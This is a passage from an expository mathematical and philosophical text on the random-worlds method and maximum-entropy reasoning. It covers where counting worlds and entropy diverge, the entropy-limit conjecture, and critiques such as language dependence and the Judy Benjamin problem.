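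Grünwald strengthens the theorem to cover groups of many draws. In the limit, such a group behaves like independent draws from the maximum-entropy distribution, even if it grows with $N$, as long as its share of the total shrinks to zero. The doctor can therefore multiply probabilities for such a group of unexamined patients, just as for two. The whole population can't be fully independent because of the constraint. For example, if we know that the throws average 4.5 and we know all but one of them, we can work out the last.

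## Where counting and maximum entropy come apart

The theorem applies when the constraints are linear and concern properties of single individuals, and when the individual in question belongs to a group with positive probability under $\mu^*$. Outside these conditions, counting worlds may give no limiting probability, or one that $\mu^*$ doesn't determine. Grove and colleagues give examples of both problems using only one or two properties.

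### Ties between distributions

If either at most about 30% of individuals have a property $P$ or at least about 70% do, two distributions tie for the greatest entropy, as we saw earlier. But worlds only have to fit within tolerances, and the two figures may have different ones, say $\tau_1$ for the 30% and $\tau_2$ for the 70%. The share with $P$ can then rise to $0.3 + \tau_1$ or fall to $0.7 - \tau_2$. Almost all worlds gather at whichever of these limits is closer to one half, so the belief that a named individual has $P$ is

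$$\begin{cases} 0.3 + \tau_1 & \text{if } \tau_1 > \tau_2,\\ 0.5 & \text{if } \tau_1 = \tau_2,\\ 0.7 - \tau_2 & \text{if } \tau_1 < \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

As the tolerances shrink, the belief can tend to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on which tolerance stays larger. Grove and colleagues call such a belief *nonrobust*, and under their definition it has no value.

In a large population, a slight difference in tolerance determines which proportion nearly all worlds are close to. With tolerances of 0.02 and 0.01, the limits are 32% and 69%, with entropies of 0.627 and 0.619. Worlds near 32% outnumber those near 69% by a factor of more than 2,000 in a population of 1,000, and by more than $10^{33}$ in a population of 10,000.

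An "or" in the constraints causes no problem when one alternative has higher entropy than the other. If the second figure were 60% instead of 70%, that alternative would have the higher entropy for any choice of small tolerances, and the belief would tend to 0.6.

Grove and colleagues add that quadratic constraints can also produce ties. For example, if $p$ is the share with $P$, the constraint $p(1-p) \le 0.21$ allows exactly the shares up to 30% and from 70%. Its single tolerance moves both cutoffs equally, so the belief that Eric has $P$ is 0.5 at every small tolerance. The limit therefore exists here, although almost no world has a share near one half. The tie still affects beliefs about two people. The belief that Eric and Ann both have $P$ is $(0.3^2 + 0.7^2)/2 = 0.29$, whereas independence would give 0.25. The belief is higher because learning that Eric has $P$ makes it more likely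 that the share is near 70%, and so that Ann has $P$ too.

### Negations and misplaced tolerances

Now suppose that about 30% or about 40% of individuals have $P$, and that the share is not about 40%. If we read the figures exactly, only 30% is possible. But the two mentions of 40% may have different tolerances. If "about 40%" allows an error of 0.02 while "not about 40%" excludes only shares within 0.01, a share between 41% and 42% satisfies both statements. Of the allowed shares, 42% has the highest entropy, so the belief that an individual has $P$ is 0.42. If both tolerances shrink in proportion, the belief tends to 0.4, which the exact reading rules out. If the excluded range is always at least as wide as the allowed one, the belief tends to 0.3.

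Grove and colleagues reject the view that 0.3 is the right answer and that the different tolerances are an artefact. If the first 40% had been 39.9%, the negation would have no effect at small tolerances, and the belief would be 0.399. Insisting on 0.3 would therefore make the answer depend on whether two rough measurements agree exactly. A reasoner who knows that both mentions refer to the same number can give them the same tolerance, and then the answer is 0.3.

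The negation causes this problem. Grove and colleagues show that without negated approximations, the maximum-entropy distributions always approach those of the exact constraints as the tolerances shrink. They also doubt that people often know only that a percentage is "not even approximately" some value.

Tolerances can cause problems even when $\mu^*$ is unique. Consider the statement "Either about 30% have $P$ and Eric is one of them, or about 30% have $P$ and he is not." The exact constraints leave only (0.3, 0.7), but the belief that Eric has $P$ is 0.3 only if the two alternatives have equal tolerances. If the "about" in the first alternative is looser than in the second, almost all worlds have a share of $P$ that only the first permits, so the belief is 1, and if it is tighter, the belief is 0.

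A question that contains a percentage can cause the same problem. Suppose we know that about 30% have $P$, and we ask how strongly to believe that about 30% have $P$. Almost all worlds lie at the upper edge of the range that the information allows, so the belief is 1 if the question has a larger tolerance than the information and 0 if it has a smaller one. In 1992 Koller and Halpern proposed a different reading of percentages in questions, which often gives more reasonable results.

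### Information missing from the maximum

Other failures occur even with linear constraints. Suppose that about 0% of animals are penguins, that about 0% of penguins fly, and that Tweety is a penguin. Direct inference gives a degree of belief of 0 that Tweety flies. But $\mu^*$ gives probability zero to both flying and flightless penguins, so $\mu^*(\text{flies} \mid \text{penguin})$ is 0/0.

No cleverer way of reading $\mu^*$ would help. If we drop the statement about penguins flying, the belief that Tweety flies becomes 0.5, but $\mu^*$ doesn't change at all. The two cases differ only while the tolerances are positive. With both tolerances at 0.01, the shares of greatest entropy are:

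| | Flying penguins | Flightless penguins |
|---|---|---|
| With "about 0% of penguins fly" | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| Without it | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Limit in both cases | 0 | 0 |

Grove and colleagues call the requirement that $\mu^*(C)$ be positive "a severe one" because it excludes most reasoning with rules and exceptions. This is why the earlier example of penguins with wings needed a separate analysis at each tolerance.

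The distribution $\mu^*$ also does not always determine the degree of belief that somebody has a property $P$. "Nobody has $P$" and "about 0% have $P$" have the same $\mu^*$, which gives $P$ probability zero, but the degree of belief that somebody has $P$ is 0 given the first statement and, as we saw, 1 given the second. With a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 individuals, only one of the about $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ assignments that fit the second statement gives $P$ to nobody.

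To answer such questions, Grove and colleagues check which kinds have members in the worlds near the entropy maximum while the tolerance is still positive. Here both kinds do, although one kind's share goes to zero in the limit.

Linear constraints, all of which must hold and none of which name individuals, rule out only some of these failures:

| Failure | Do linear constraints rule it out? | What else the theorem requires |
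|---|---|---|
| "At most 30% or at least 70%" | Yes | |
| "Not about 40%" | Yes | |
| Eric's properties tied to different tolerances | Yes | |
| A percentage in the question | No | The question must be about an individual |
| Vanishing penguins | No | $\mu^*(C) > 0$ |
| "Nobody" versus "almost nobody" | No | The question must be about an individual |

### Why relations break the argument

The failures so far concern properties of single individuals. Relations raise a deeper difficulty, because a finite list of kinds no longer summarises a world. With the relation "was infected by", we can say that a person infected nobody, exactly one person, exactly two, and so on without end, and whether the people they infected went on to infect others. Each description could define a new kind. Grove and colleagues point out that in almost all large worlds with a single two-place relation, no two individuals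 satisfy the same set of descriptions. Every individual would then be the only member of its kind, so a list of proportions would be useless.

The entropy of the ordinary kinds can also give a badly wrong answer. Suppose all we know is that infection happens only between people with jaundice. This puts no limit on the share of people with jaundice, so maximum entropy over the two kinds gives one half. To count worlds, choose $m$ jaundiced people out of $N$, then decide for each of the $m^2$ ordered pairs whether the infection occurred. The number of worlds is

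$$\binom{N}{m}\, 2^{m^2}.$$

The second factor grows so fast that worlds where everyone has jaundice outnumber all the others combined. With ten people, they already make up 99.998% of the total. The degree of belief that Eric has jaundice therefore tends to 1.

The question can use predicates that aren't unary, even though the information can't. If the doctor knows only the two facts about jaundice and hepatitis, we can still ask whether anyone infected Eric. The share of worlds where nobody did is $2^{-N}$, so the belief that somebody did tends to 1. A more general theorem in Grove and colleagues' paper covers many such questions by combining $\mu^*$ with earlier results on purely logical statements. Direct inference also still works, since it only requires moving a name from one individual to another.

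### Beliefs that no program can compute

Limits can fail to exist even when the information contains no percentages. Suppose that partnership is mutual, nobody is their own partner, nobody has two partners, and at most one person has none. Then everyone has a partner if the population size $N$ is even, and exactly one person has none if $N$ is odd. The degree of belief that everyone has a partner therefore alternates between 1 and 0 as $N$ grows. The degree of belief that Eric has a partner still tends to 1, because it is 1 when $N$ is even and $1 - 1/N$ when $N$ is odd.

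In two companion papers from 1993, Grove and colleagues studied information that consists only of logical statements. If the statements use only properties of single individuals and are consistent with arbitrarily large worlds, the limiting belief always exists and a program can compute it. They proved that if the language includes even one two-place relation, no general procedure can compute the belief, or even decide whether it exists. This holds even if the language can't express that two names refer to the same individual and nests quantifiers such as "every" and "some" only two deep.

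Logicians know many results of this type. A relation can arrange individuals in a sequence, and further statements can make that sequence describe the run of a computer program. A question about the worlds that fit these statements can then depend on whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide for all programs.

Grove and colleagues conjectured in 1994 that counting worlds has no useful connection with entropy once the information includes relations. They suspected that maximum entropy has "no role whatsoever" there, but admitted that they could not say how to state this as a theorem. They also made the weaker prediction that any generalised entropy principle would either apply to very few cases or be useless for computation.

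### Counting large networks

Later work on large networks tests the conjecture. A network, or *graph*, records one mutual relation, such as friendship. Its *edge density* is the share of pairs who are friends, and its *triangle density* is the share of triples who are all friends. If friendships were independent and each had probability $e$, the triangle density would be $e^3$.

To describe a large graph, mathematicians place the individuals along a line from 0 to 1 and let $W(x,y)$ be the chance that a person near $x$ and a person near $y$ are friends. The function $W$ is a *graph limit*, or *graphon*. Among graphs that resemble $W$, each pair of people contributes the entropy $h(W(x,y))$ of a yes/no choice, so the number of such graphs is roughly

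$$\exp\left(\frac{N^2}{2} \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 h\big(W(x,y)\big)\,dx\,dy\right).$$

Chatterjee and Varadhan made this kind of count rigorous in *The large deviation principle for the Erdős–Rényi random graph* (2011). Radin and Sadun applied it to fixed edge and triangle densities in *Phase transitions in a complex network* (2013). They let the graph grow first and then let the tolerances on the densities shrink, as the random-worlds method does. The number of fitting graphs then depends on the integral's largest value among graphons with the required densities.

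Suppose half of all pairs are friends, but only 6.1% of triples are triangles, about half the 12.5% that independence would give. We can find the maximum-entropy graphon by hand. Write $W = \tfrac12 + g$, where $g$ averages zero, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average of $g^2$.

1. The entropy $h(\tfrac12 + g)$ is a decreasing, concave function of $g^2$. Its average is therefore at most $h(\tfrac12 + \sigma)$.
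2. Multiplying out the triangle density gives $\tfrac18$, plus a term that is never negative, plus the average of $g(x,y)\,g(y,z)\,g(z,x)$. This last average is at least $-\sigma^3$.
3. So $0.061 \ge 0.125 - \sigma^3$, which requires $\sigma \ge 0.4$. The average entropy is then at most $h(0.9) \approx 0.325$.

A population split into two equal camps reaches this bound when two people are friends with probability 0.1 if they are in the same camp and 0.9 if they are in different camps. Any other graphon makes at least one of the steps a strict inequality, unless it differs only in who belongs to which camp.

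Almost all fitting graphs therefore look like two camps, though nothing in the information refers to camps. The camps affect beliefs about individuals. If Eric and Ann have a friend in common, the belief that they are friends is 0.061/0.25, or about 0.24, compared with 0.5 if we know nothing about their friends. The two densities alone don't determine the 0.24, because they don't fix how often two people are both friends with a given third person.

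An entropy does govern some counts of worlds with relations, so the strongest form of the 1994 conjecture was too pessimistic. But this is the entropy of links between pairs, which replaces the entropy of kinds, and it applies only to information about the densities of small patterns. If everyone has exactly one partner, the share of pairs who are partners tends to zero as the population grows, so the graphon is zero everywhere. The graphon is the same if everyone has exactly two partners, so the limit no longer contains the information we need, as with the vanishing penguins.

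### Does the maximum stay unique?

The earlier proof of uniqueness fails for graphons because triangle density depends on products of the unknown probabilities. Take two populations with the camps just described, where each camp in one contains half of each camp in the other. Averaging their friendship probabilities keeps the edge density at one half but raises the triangle density from 0.061 to 0.109. The average no longer satisfies the constraint, so we can't use it to rule out a tie for maximum entropy.

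Uniqueness can therefore hold only up to renaming the individuals, and it requires a separate argument. The argument about the camps establishes it for that example. Radin, Ren and Sadun (2014), in *The asymptotics of large constrained graphs*, used local estimates and simulations to study other densities. They found a well-defined typical graph with two groups for more than 95% of the possible combinations of edge and triangle density. The groups can differ in size, and the structure changes abruptly along certain curves. If two different structures had equal entropy at some point, entropy alone could not determine a belief, as in the tie between 30% and 70%.

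Hatami and Norine proved in *Undecidability of linear inequalities in graph homomorphism densities* (2011) that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary linear inequality between pattern densities holds in every graph. So no algorithm can check, in general, whether constraints on such densities are consistent. Grove and colleagues' weaker prediction, that a generalised entropy principle would have narrow scope or little computational value, has held up much better than their stronger one.

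### Fixed numbers and fixed averages

Gibbs's two ensembles can also disagree for networks. One ensemble fixes a quantity exactly, and the other fixes only its average. Squartini, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2015), in *Breaking of ensemble equivalence in networks*, found that the two agree if we constrain the total number of links but disagree if we constrain every individual's number of links.

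Partnerships give the simplest example. If everyone among $N$ people has exactly one partner, the logarithm of the number of possible networks is approximately

$$\frac{N}{2}\ln N - \frac{N}{2}.$$

If everyone has one partner only on average, the maximum-entropy distribution makes each pair partners independently with probability $1/(N-1)$. Its entropy is approximately

$$\frac{N}{2}\ln N + \frac{N}{2}.$$

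The difference is about $N$, or 1 per person, and the per-person difference doesn't shrink as the population grows. For 100 people it is 0.99. If we instead fix only the total, at 50 partnerships, the difference is 0.03 per person and tends to zero.

If we count only worlds in which everyone has exactly one partner, the belief that Eric has exactly one is 1. If the constraint holds only on average, that belief is about 0.37, as is the belief that he has none. In both versions, the probability that he and Ann are partners is $1/(N-1)$.

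The ensembles give different results because the number of constraints grows with the population. The doctor's two percentages remain two constraints in a city of any size, but "everyone has exactly one partner" adds a constraint for each person. Maximising entropy over whole worlds with constraints that hold only on average, as Wilhelm does for relations, can therefore give a different result from counting the worlds that satisfy the constraints exactly.

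### Infinitely many individuals

Another approach starts with an infinite population in which every individual has a name, $t_1, t_2, t_3$ and so on. There are now two ways to maximise entropy. Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2021), in *Towards the entropy-limit conjecture*, ask whether both give the same result.

Barnett and Paris proposed the *entropy-limit* approach in 2008. The reasoner treats the first $n$ individuals as the only ones that exist, so "everyone has jaundice" becomes "$t_1$ has jaundice and $t_2$ has jaundice and ... and $t_n$ has jaundice". The reasoner then finds the maximum-entropy distribution over complete descriptions of these $n$ individuals and lets $n$ grow.

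The *maximal-entropy* approach, due to the philosopher Jon Williamson, considers only probability functions that cover the whole infinite population and satisfy the information for that population. For each $n$, such a function has an entropy over descriptions of the first $n$ individuals. One function has greater entropy than another if its entropy is higher for every $n$ from some point on. The reasoner uses the maximal functions, meaning those for which no other function has greater entropy. This comparison can leave two functions unranked, so there may be several maximal functions. There may also be none.

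Both approaches use the entropy of a distribution over worlds, whereas earlier sections used the entropy over kinds instead. If the information is certain, the maximum-entropy distribution for $n$ individuals is uniform over the descriptions that fit that information. The entropy-limit approach then counts equally weighted worlds, much as the random-worlds method does. The comparison therefore tests whether counting in ever larger finite populations agrees with comparing entropies in an infinite one.

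In 2017 Williamson stated the *entropy-limit conjecture*. If the limit from finite populations exists and satisfies the original information, it is the only function with maximal entropy. Some examples from Landes and colleagues, restated in terms of patients, show the agreement:

- **"Somebody has jaundice."** For $n$ people, this excludes one description out of $2^n$. In the limit each person independently has jaundice with probability one half, and the infinite version gives the same result.
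- **"If anybody has jaundice, Eric does."** Either Eric has jaundice and the others are unrestricted, which allows $2^{n-1}$ descriptions, or nobody has it, which adds one more. Both approaches give a belief of 1 that Eric has jaundice and one half for anyone else.
- **"Everyone infected somebody."** This holds in a share $(1 - 2^{-n})^n$ of all descriptions, which is 99% for ten people and tends to 1. It therefore has no effect on beliefs about particular people in either approach.

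The information can also be uncertain. If the probability that everyone has jaundice is 0.7, both approaches give a belief of $0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85$ that a particular person does.

### Someone who infected everybody

The harder cases mix "some" and "all". Landes (2020), in *The Entropy-Limit (Conjecture) for Σ2-Premisses*, examines a statement equivalent to "someone infected everybody". Among ten people, this is true in about 1% of descriptions. In the descriptions where it is true, as the population grows, the person who infected everybody is almost certainly not among the first few people listed. Infections among those first few are then as random as if we had no information, so the entropy limit is the uniform function.

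But under the uniform function, the probability that someone infected everybody in an infinite population is zero. Any particular person infected the first $m$ people with probability $2^{-m}$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows, so the probability that this person infected everybody is zero. Summing these zeros over the countably many people still gives zero. The limit therefore contradicts the information it was derived from.

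The infinite approach gives no answer either, because Rafiee Rad had shown that for every function that satisfies the statement, there is another that does and has greater entropy. Roughly, we can always raise the entropy by letting the person who infected everybody appear later in the list.

Landes argues that this doesn't refute the conjecture, although only one of the methods gives an answer, because a limit that violates the information should count as undefined. He adds that the conjecture becomes stronger, since it now applies to fewer cases and so has fewer ways to fail. But the narrower scope also makes the conjecture less useful, because agreement between the methods can't help a reasoner whose information falls outside that scope.

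The proved and problematic cases so far, for information held with certainty, are:

| Information | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of single individuals | "Everyone with hepatitis has jaundice" | Proved |
| Only "some" | "Somebody infected Eric" | Proved |
| Only "all" | "Nobody infected themselves" | Proved in 2021 |
| "Some", then "all" | "Someone infected everybody" | Neither method gives a usable answer here |
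| "All", then "some" | "Everyone infected somebody" | They agree here, but the finite limit doesn't always exist |

Landes and colleagues also proved the conjecture for a single statement with a given probability, if the conjecture holds for both the statement and its negation. Another of their theorems covers certain cases where the entropies of the finite distributions approach that of a single function on the infinite population.

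Some information cannot be true of any finite population. Suppose everyone is shorter than somebody, nobody is shorter than themselves, and if A is shorter than B and B is shorter than C, then A is shorter than C. An infinite population can satisfy all three statements, but a finite one cannot, because its tallest member would not be shorter than anybody. With no finite worlds to count, neither random worlds nor the entropy limit can give a belief.

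### When the infinite maximum is unique

Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2022), in *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic*, give a condition that guarantees a unique maximum. They call a function a *limit in entropy* if, as $n$ grows, its entropy over the first $n$ individuals gets arbitrarily close to the greatest entropy that any function satisfying the information can have over those individuals. There is at most one limit in entropy, and if it satisfies the information, it is the only function with maximal entropy.

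Suppose that either Eric has jaundice or someone infected everybody. The uniform function is the limit in entropy, but it fails the last condition because it gives this statement a probability of only one half. The correct answer makes Eric certain to have jaundice and leaves everything else uniform. Finite counts support this. With ten people, Eric has jaundice in about 99% of the worlds that fit the statement, because worlds where someone infected everybody are so rare.

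The same reasoning makes many problems computable. In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2023), Williamson describes a method that replaces each piece of information with a simpler statement about finitely many facts. It treats parts that are almost certain under the uniform function as true and parts that are almost impossible as false. For example, if the probability is 0.9 that either Ann has jaundice or everybody has a rash, the degree of belief that Ann has jaundice is also 0.9, because the uniform function gives "everybody has a rash" probability zero.

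This is consistent with the undecidability results for counting, because the method works only if the simplified statements can all have their required probabilities. Rules such as "nobody has two partners" have probability zero under the uniform function, so the method doesn't cover cases where they are required to be certain. The descriptions of computer programs that make limiting beliefs undecidable generally rely on such rules.

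Williamson's 2023 survey lists no counterexample to the entropy-limit conjecture and calls its status one of the field's central open questions. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) raises a difficulty about a framework that both sides of the conjecture share, which is a conflict between rich languages and computable probabilities. It traces this conflict to two common assumptions, a fixed population and the *Gaifman condition*. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability that somebody has a property is the limit, as $n$ grows, of the probability that one of the first $n$ named individuals has it. The argument about the person who infected everybody relies on this condition, since without it the probability that such a person exists need not be zero.

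## Whether the count justifies maximum entropy as a rule for belief

The theorem describes what happens in most worlds. It becomes a rule for belief only with further premises:

1. Every world that fits the information deserves equal weight.
2. The list of properties is the right one for describing individuals.
3. Eric is typical of the groups that the doctor knows he belongs to.
4. The information fixes proportions in a large population.

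If the doctor accepts all four, the belief that an unexamined Eric has jaundice should be 0.623. Critics have attacked each premise.

### Equal weights and learning from samples

Suppose a population has four members, and we find that the first three have jaundice. Two of the 16 assignments remain, one where the fourth person has jaundice and one where they do not. If we weight the assignments equally, our degree of belief that the fourth person has jaundice is 1/2, the same as before we examined anybody. In a larger population, our degree of belief about the thousandth person would still be 1/2 after we had found jaundice in the first 999. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied such weightings around 1950, and Bacchus and colleagues report that he apparently lost his enthusiasm for this one because it does not allow learning from observations.

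The random-worlds method doesn't generalize from samples. If 90% of the birds in a sample fly, the method still gives a belief of 1/2 that a bird outside the sample flies, because it treats sampled and unsampled birds as unrelated populations.

Other weightings do learn. One of them gives equal weight to each possible *number* of jaundiced people, from zero to four, and then divides that weight among the worlds with that number:

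| | Equal weight for each world | Equal weight for each number |
|---|---|---|
| All four have jaundice | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| Only the fourth does not | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| Belief that the fourth has jaundice | 1/2 | 4/5 |

In general, if $s$ of the $n$ people examined have jaundice, the second weighting gives a belief of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ that the next person has it, which is Laplace's rule of succession. Carnap later gave a formula that covers both weightings, $(s + \lambda/2)/(n + \lambda)$. Laplace's rule has $\lambda = 2$, and equal weight for each world corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$, which keeps the belief at $1/2$ whatever the evidence.

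The *random-propensities* method, a variant that Bacchus and colleagues proposed in 1992, gives the same figures in this example. It assumes that each property has an unknown propensity, initially equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each jaundiced person we meet is evidence that the propensity for jaundice is high. Its drawback is that it generalizes from groups that are nothing like a random sample. If all we know is that every giraffe is tall, the method implies that almost every animal is tall. With 100 giraffes known to be tall, Laplace's rule gives a belief of 101/102 that the next animal is tall, even if that animal is a mouse.

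The concentration theorem no longer holds under a weighting that allows learning from observations. Concentration happens because some proportion vectors have exponentially more worlds than others, and giving every vector the same total weight removes the effect of that difference. For example, if at most 30% of individuals have a property, this weighting gives a degree of belief of 0.15 that a given individual has it, the middle of the allowed range, whereas maximum entropy gives 0.3.

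With several kinds, giving each vector equal weight leads to the *centre-of-mass rule*, which *Constraints as Data* (Jaeger 2001) attributes to Druzdzel and van der Gaag. The reasoner adopts the average of all the distributions in the solution set. For a three-sided die that averages 2, the solutions run from (0, 1, 0) to (1/2, 0, 1/2), so the rule gives (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), whereas maximum entropy gives each face 1/3. The rule has its own difficulty with conditional probabilities. At the midpoint of the jaundice segment, 50% of people are jaundiced. But if we first allow a tolerance around the 80%, the segment becomes a thin triangle that is wider where jaundice is more common, and at its centre of mass two thirds of people are jaundiced, however small the tolerance.

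Bacchus and colleagues reply that their method starts from statistics that the reasoner already accepts. Someone who trusts a sample can add "about 90% of birds fly" to the information, or add that this statement has a probability of at least 0.9. This describes the method's purpose fairly, but it is hard to reconcile with the first premise. The doctor's 80% presumably came from a sample of patients, and a reasoner who gave every world equal weight would have had no reason to extend that figure to anyone outside the sample.

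### Which properties to count

Suppose that "white" is the only property in the language and we know nothing about an object. Our degree of belief that it is white is then 1/2. If we replace "not white" with two properties, red and blue, and state that everything is exactly one of white, red or blue, the degree of belief falls to 1/3, although we have learned nothing about the object. Bacchus and colleagues, who give this example, call this sensitivity to definitions perhaps the most disturbing feature of their method.

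Adding eye colour to the jaundice example did not cause this problem because it split every kind into the same number of new kinds, whereas red and blue split only the non-white kind. A world of ten objects with three white ones becomes $2^7 = 128$ worlds, because each of the other seven can be red or blue, while a world with seven white ones becomes only $2^3 = 8$. The refinement therefore gives more weight to worlds with few white objects.

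The doctor's answer is just as sensitive. If the doctor's records divide people without jaundice into two kinds but don't divide those with jaundice, the degree of belief that Eric has jaundice drops from 0.623 to $1.65/3.65 \approx 0.45$. The degree of belief that he has hepatitis given that he has jaundice stays at 0.8 because it comes from direct inference.

Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives an example with the same contrast, in which half of all birds fly. In a language with the properties "bird" and "flies", there are four equally probable kinds of animal, so an arbitrary animal is a bird with probability 1/2. In a language with the properties "bird" and "flying bird", only three kinds are possible, since every flying bird is a bird, and the probability becomes 2/3. In both languages, a bird flies with probability 1/2.

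They then ask whether any method could avoid the problem, and prove that a method whose conclusions never depend on the representation, and which also ignores irrelevant information, can do essentially no more than logical deduction. With such a method, one could conclude only that the share of people with jaundice is between 0 and 1. A method that never depends on the representation also cannot include a default assumption that two properties are independent when nothing connects them. The result still holds if the method gives intervals instead of single numbers.

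So language dependence is a poor reason to prefer another rule of the same scope, since the centre-of-mass rule also depends on language. Halpern and Koller conclude that the choice of language carries information, and they construct methods that are insensitive to a limited class of changes. A reasoner might accept replacing "colourful" by "red, blue or green" but not replacing "red" by "sparrow". Their conclusion helps defend maximum entropy if someone chose the properties for a reason, such as their role in diagnosis. If the list only reflects which boxes a form happens to contain, the 0.623 depends on how the form was designed.

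### Whether Eric is typical

Direct inference moves the name "Eric" freely among the members of a group. But Eric is in the surgery, and people with jaundice go to doctors more often than healthy people do. Suppose that 5% of the population has jaundice, and that on a given day 20% of jaundiced people and 2% of the others visit a doctor. Among visitors, the share with jaundice is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.34.$$

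A doctor who knows all three figures can state them as constraints, and counting worlds then gives 0.34. A doctor who knows only the 5% figure gets 0.05, because maximum entropy makes visiting independent of jaundice when no constraint connects them. One can correctly reply that the second doctor has left out something relevant, but most of what a doctor knows about a patient comes without percentages, and the method treats all of it as irrelevant by default.

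### Where the constraints come from

In the theorem, a constraint is a fact about the population. In his applications, Jaynes instead starts from an observed average and requires the expected value under the new distribution to equal it. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, finds Jaynes's argument for this step unsatisfactory and examines several alternatives to it. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, last updated in July 2025, calls the step "completely unmotivated in logic or probability theory".

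The difficulty appears after a single throw. If a die lands on six, the observed average is 6, and the only distribution with an expected value of 6 gives six a probability of 1, whereas Laplace's rule for six faces gives it $(1+1)/(1+6) = 2/7$.

Even after thousands of throws, the count justifies maximum-entropy beliefs only for some questions. Van Campenhout and Cover showed that if a large number $N$ of throws of a fair die average 4.5, each of those throws has roughly the maximum-entropy probabilities. But if all sequences are weighted equally, throw $N+1$ still has probability 1/6 for every face. To predict it from the average, we need to weight the sequences so that earlier throws change the probabilities of later ones.

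A Bayesian can supply one by starting with a uniform distribution over all possible biases of the die. After a very large number of throws that average 4.5, the probabilities for the next throw are the centre of mass of all distributions with that average:

| Face | Maximum entropy | Uniform start over biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 |
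| 5 | 0.240 | 0.261 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.342 |

The two columns are close, but they need not be, as we saw with the three-sided die. *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* (2009) makes similar comparisons for fifteen dice problems to examine when the principle gives unreasonable results and when one may set the expectation equal to the average.

The result also depends on which averages are constrained. Someone with Wolf's complete counts could constrain all six frequencies, and maximum entropy would return those same frequencies. Constraining only the average amounts to assuming that nothing else in the data matters. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* adds that an expected value can be very untypical. Some random-graph models have two common outcomes with the expected value between them, so a model fitted to an observed average may almost never produce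 that average. In *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Foley and Scharfenaker (2024) use direct observations in the likelihood, as in ordinary Bayesian inference, and use information about expected values to restrict the prior distribution, either exactly or within a tolerance.

**Constraints as data.** Jaeger objects that maximum entropy ignores how we came to have the constraints. In one example, we overhear one stranger say that Jones got at least 45% of the votes and another say that Smith got at least 5%, and we learn that nobody else ran. Smith's share is between 5% and 55%, so maximum entropy gives 50%. Most people would guess about 10%, because the two figures sound like a report from when half the votes had been counted. In another example, medical experts place one probability between 0.41 and 0.51 and a second between 0.49 and 0.61. Maximum entropy sets both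 to 0.5, although the experts evidently think the second is larger.

Jaeger proposes treating the constraints as random data and choosing the distribution that makes them most likely. This approach requires a model of how people come to state constraints, but it can handle statements that contradict each other, since some of them may be false.

A reasoner who counts worlds doesn't reach the intuitive answer even if we include the partial count as information, as a defender of maximum entropy can say we should have. Smith has 5% of all votes from the half already counted. With equal weights, the reasoner again fails to learn from the sample and expects the uncounted half to split evenly, so the belief that an arbitrary voter chose Smith is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30.

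**Friedman and Shimony's argument.** In *Jaynes' Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory* (1971), Friedman and Shimony argued that the rule conflicts with probability theory itself. Their point is easy to see with a three-sided die. Before any information arrives, the probability of a 2 is 1/3. If we then learn that the expected value is $r$, the three faces get weights $1/x$, 1 and $x$ for some $x$ that depends on $r$, so

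$$\Pr(2) = \frac{1}{1/x + 1 + x}.$$

This is 1/3 when $r = 2$ and smaller for every other $r$. At $r = 2.5$ it is 0.268. By the law of total probability, our present belief must be the average of the beliefs we might hold after learning $r$, weighted by how likely we think each $r$ is. Since only $r = 2$ gives 1/3 and every other value gives less, the average can equal 1/3 only if we are already certain that $r = 2$. So a person who follows the rule and knows nothing about a die seems to have to be certain that it is balanced.

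One reply is that "the expected value is $r$" is a requirement on our beliefs, not an event with a probability, so the law of total probability doesn't apply to it. In *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, Williamson (2009) goes further and argues that cases where maximum-entropy updating differs from Bayesian conditioning count against conditioning.

Someone who justifies the rule by counting can't give either reply, because in counting the constraint is an event, namely a set of worlds. But they can accept Friedman and Shimony's conclusion. If all sequences of 1,000 throws have equal weight, 95% of them have an average between 1.95 and 2.05, and in the limit of infinitely many throws a reasoner is certain in advance that the average will be 2. The calculation is consistent, and it shows how strong an opinion equal weights express, the same opinion that prevents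 the reasoner from learning.

### Judy Benjamin

The best-known test case is about learning a conditional probability, as the doctor does. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, took it from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin's patrol is lost during war games. The area has a friendly Blue half and a Red half, each divided into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four quadrants a probability of 1/4. Then an officer radios that he doesn't know whether the patrol is in Red territory, but that if it is, the probability is 3/4 that it is in the Red Headquarters area.

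Maximum entropy gives the following update:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red, Headquarters | 0.250 | 0.351 |
| Red, Second Company | 0.250 | 0.117 |
| Blue | 0.500 | 0.533 |

The message is only about the Red half, but Judy becomes more confident that she is in the Blue half. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of the enemy's headquarters was causing her "to indulge in wishful thinking". The probability of Blue rises with the odds, reaching 0.58 at 7 to 1 and approaching 2/3 as the odds increase without limit.

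Counting explains the shift. If there are 80 patrols, each equally likely to be in any quadrant, the message can be read as saying that those in Red territory are divided 3 to 1. Before the message, worlds with 36 patrols in Red territory are as common as worlds with 44. The message rules out most of both, but a larger share of those with 44. About one in 730 of the ways to place 36 patrols in Red territory divides them exactly 3 to 1, compared with one in 2,300 for 44 patrols. Worlds with 36 patrols in Red territory therefore become about three times as common as worlds with 44, so Judy should lean towards Blue. The jaundice example shifts for the same reason when the doctor learns the 80%.

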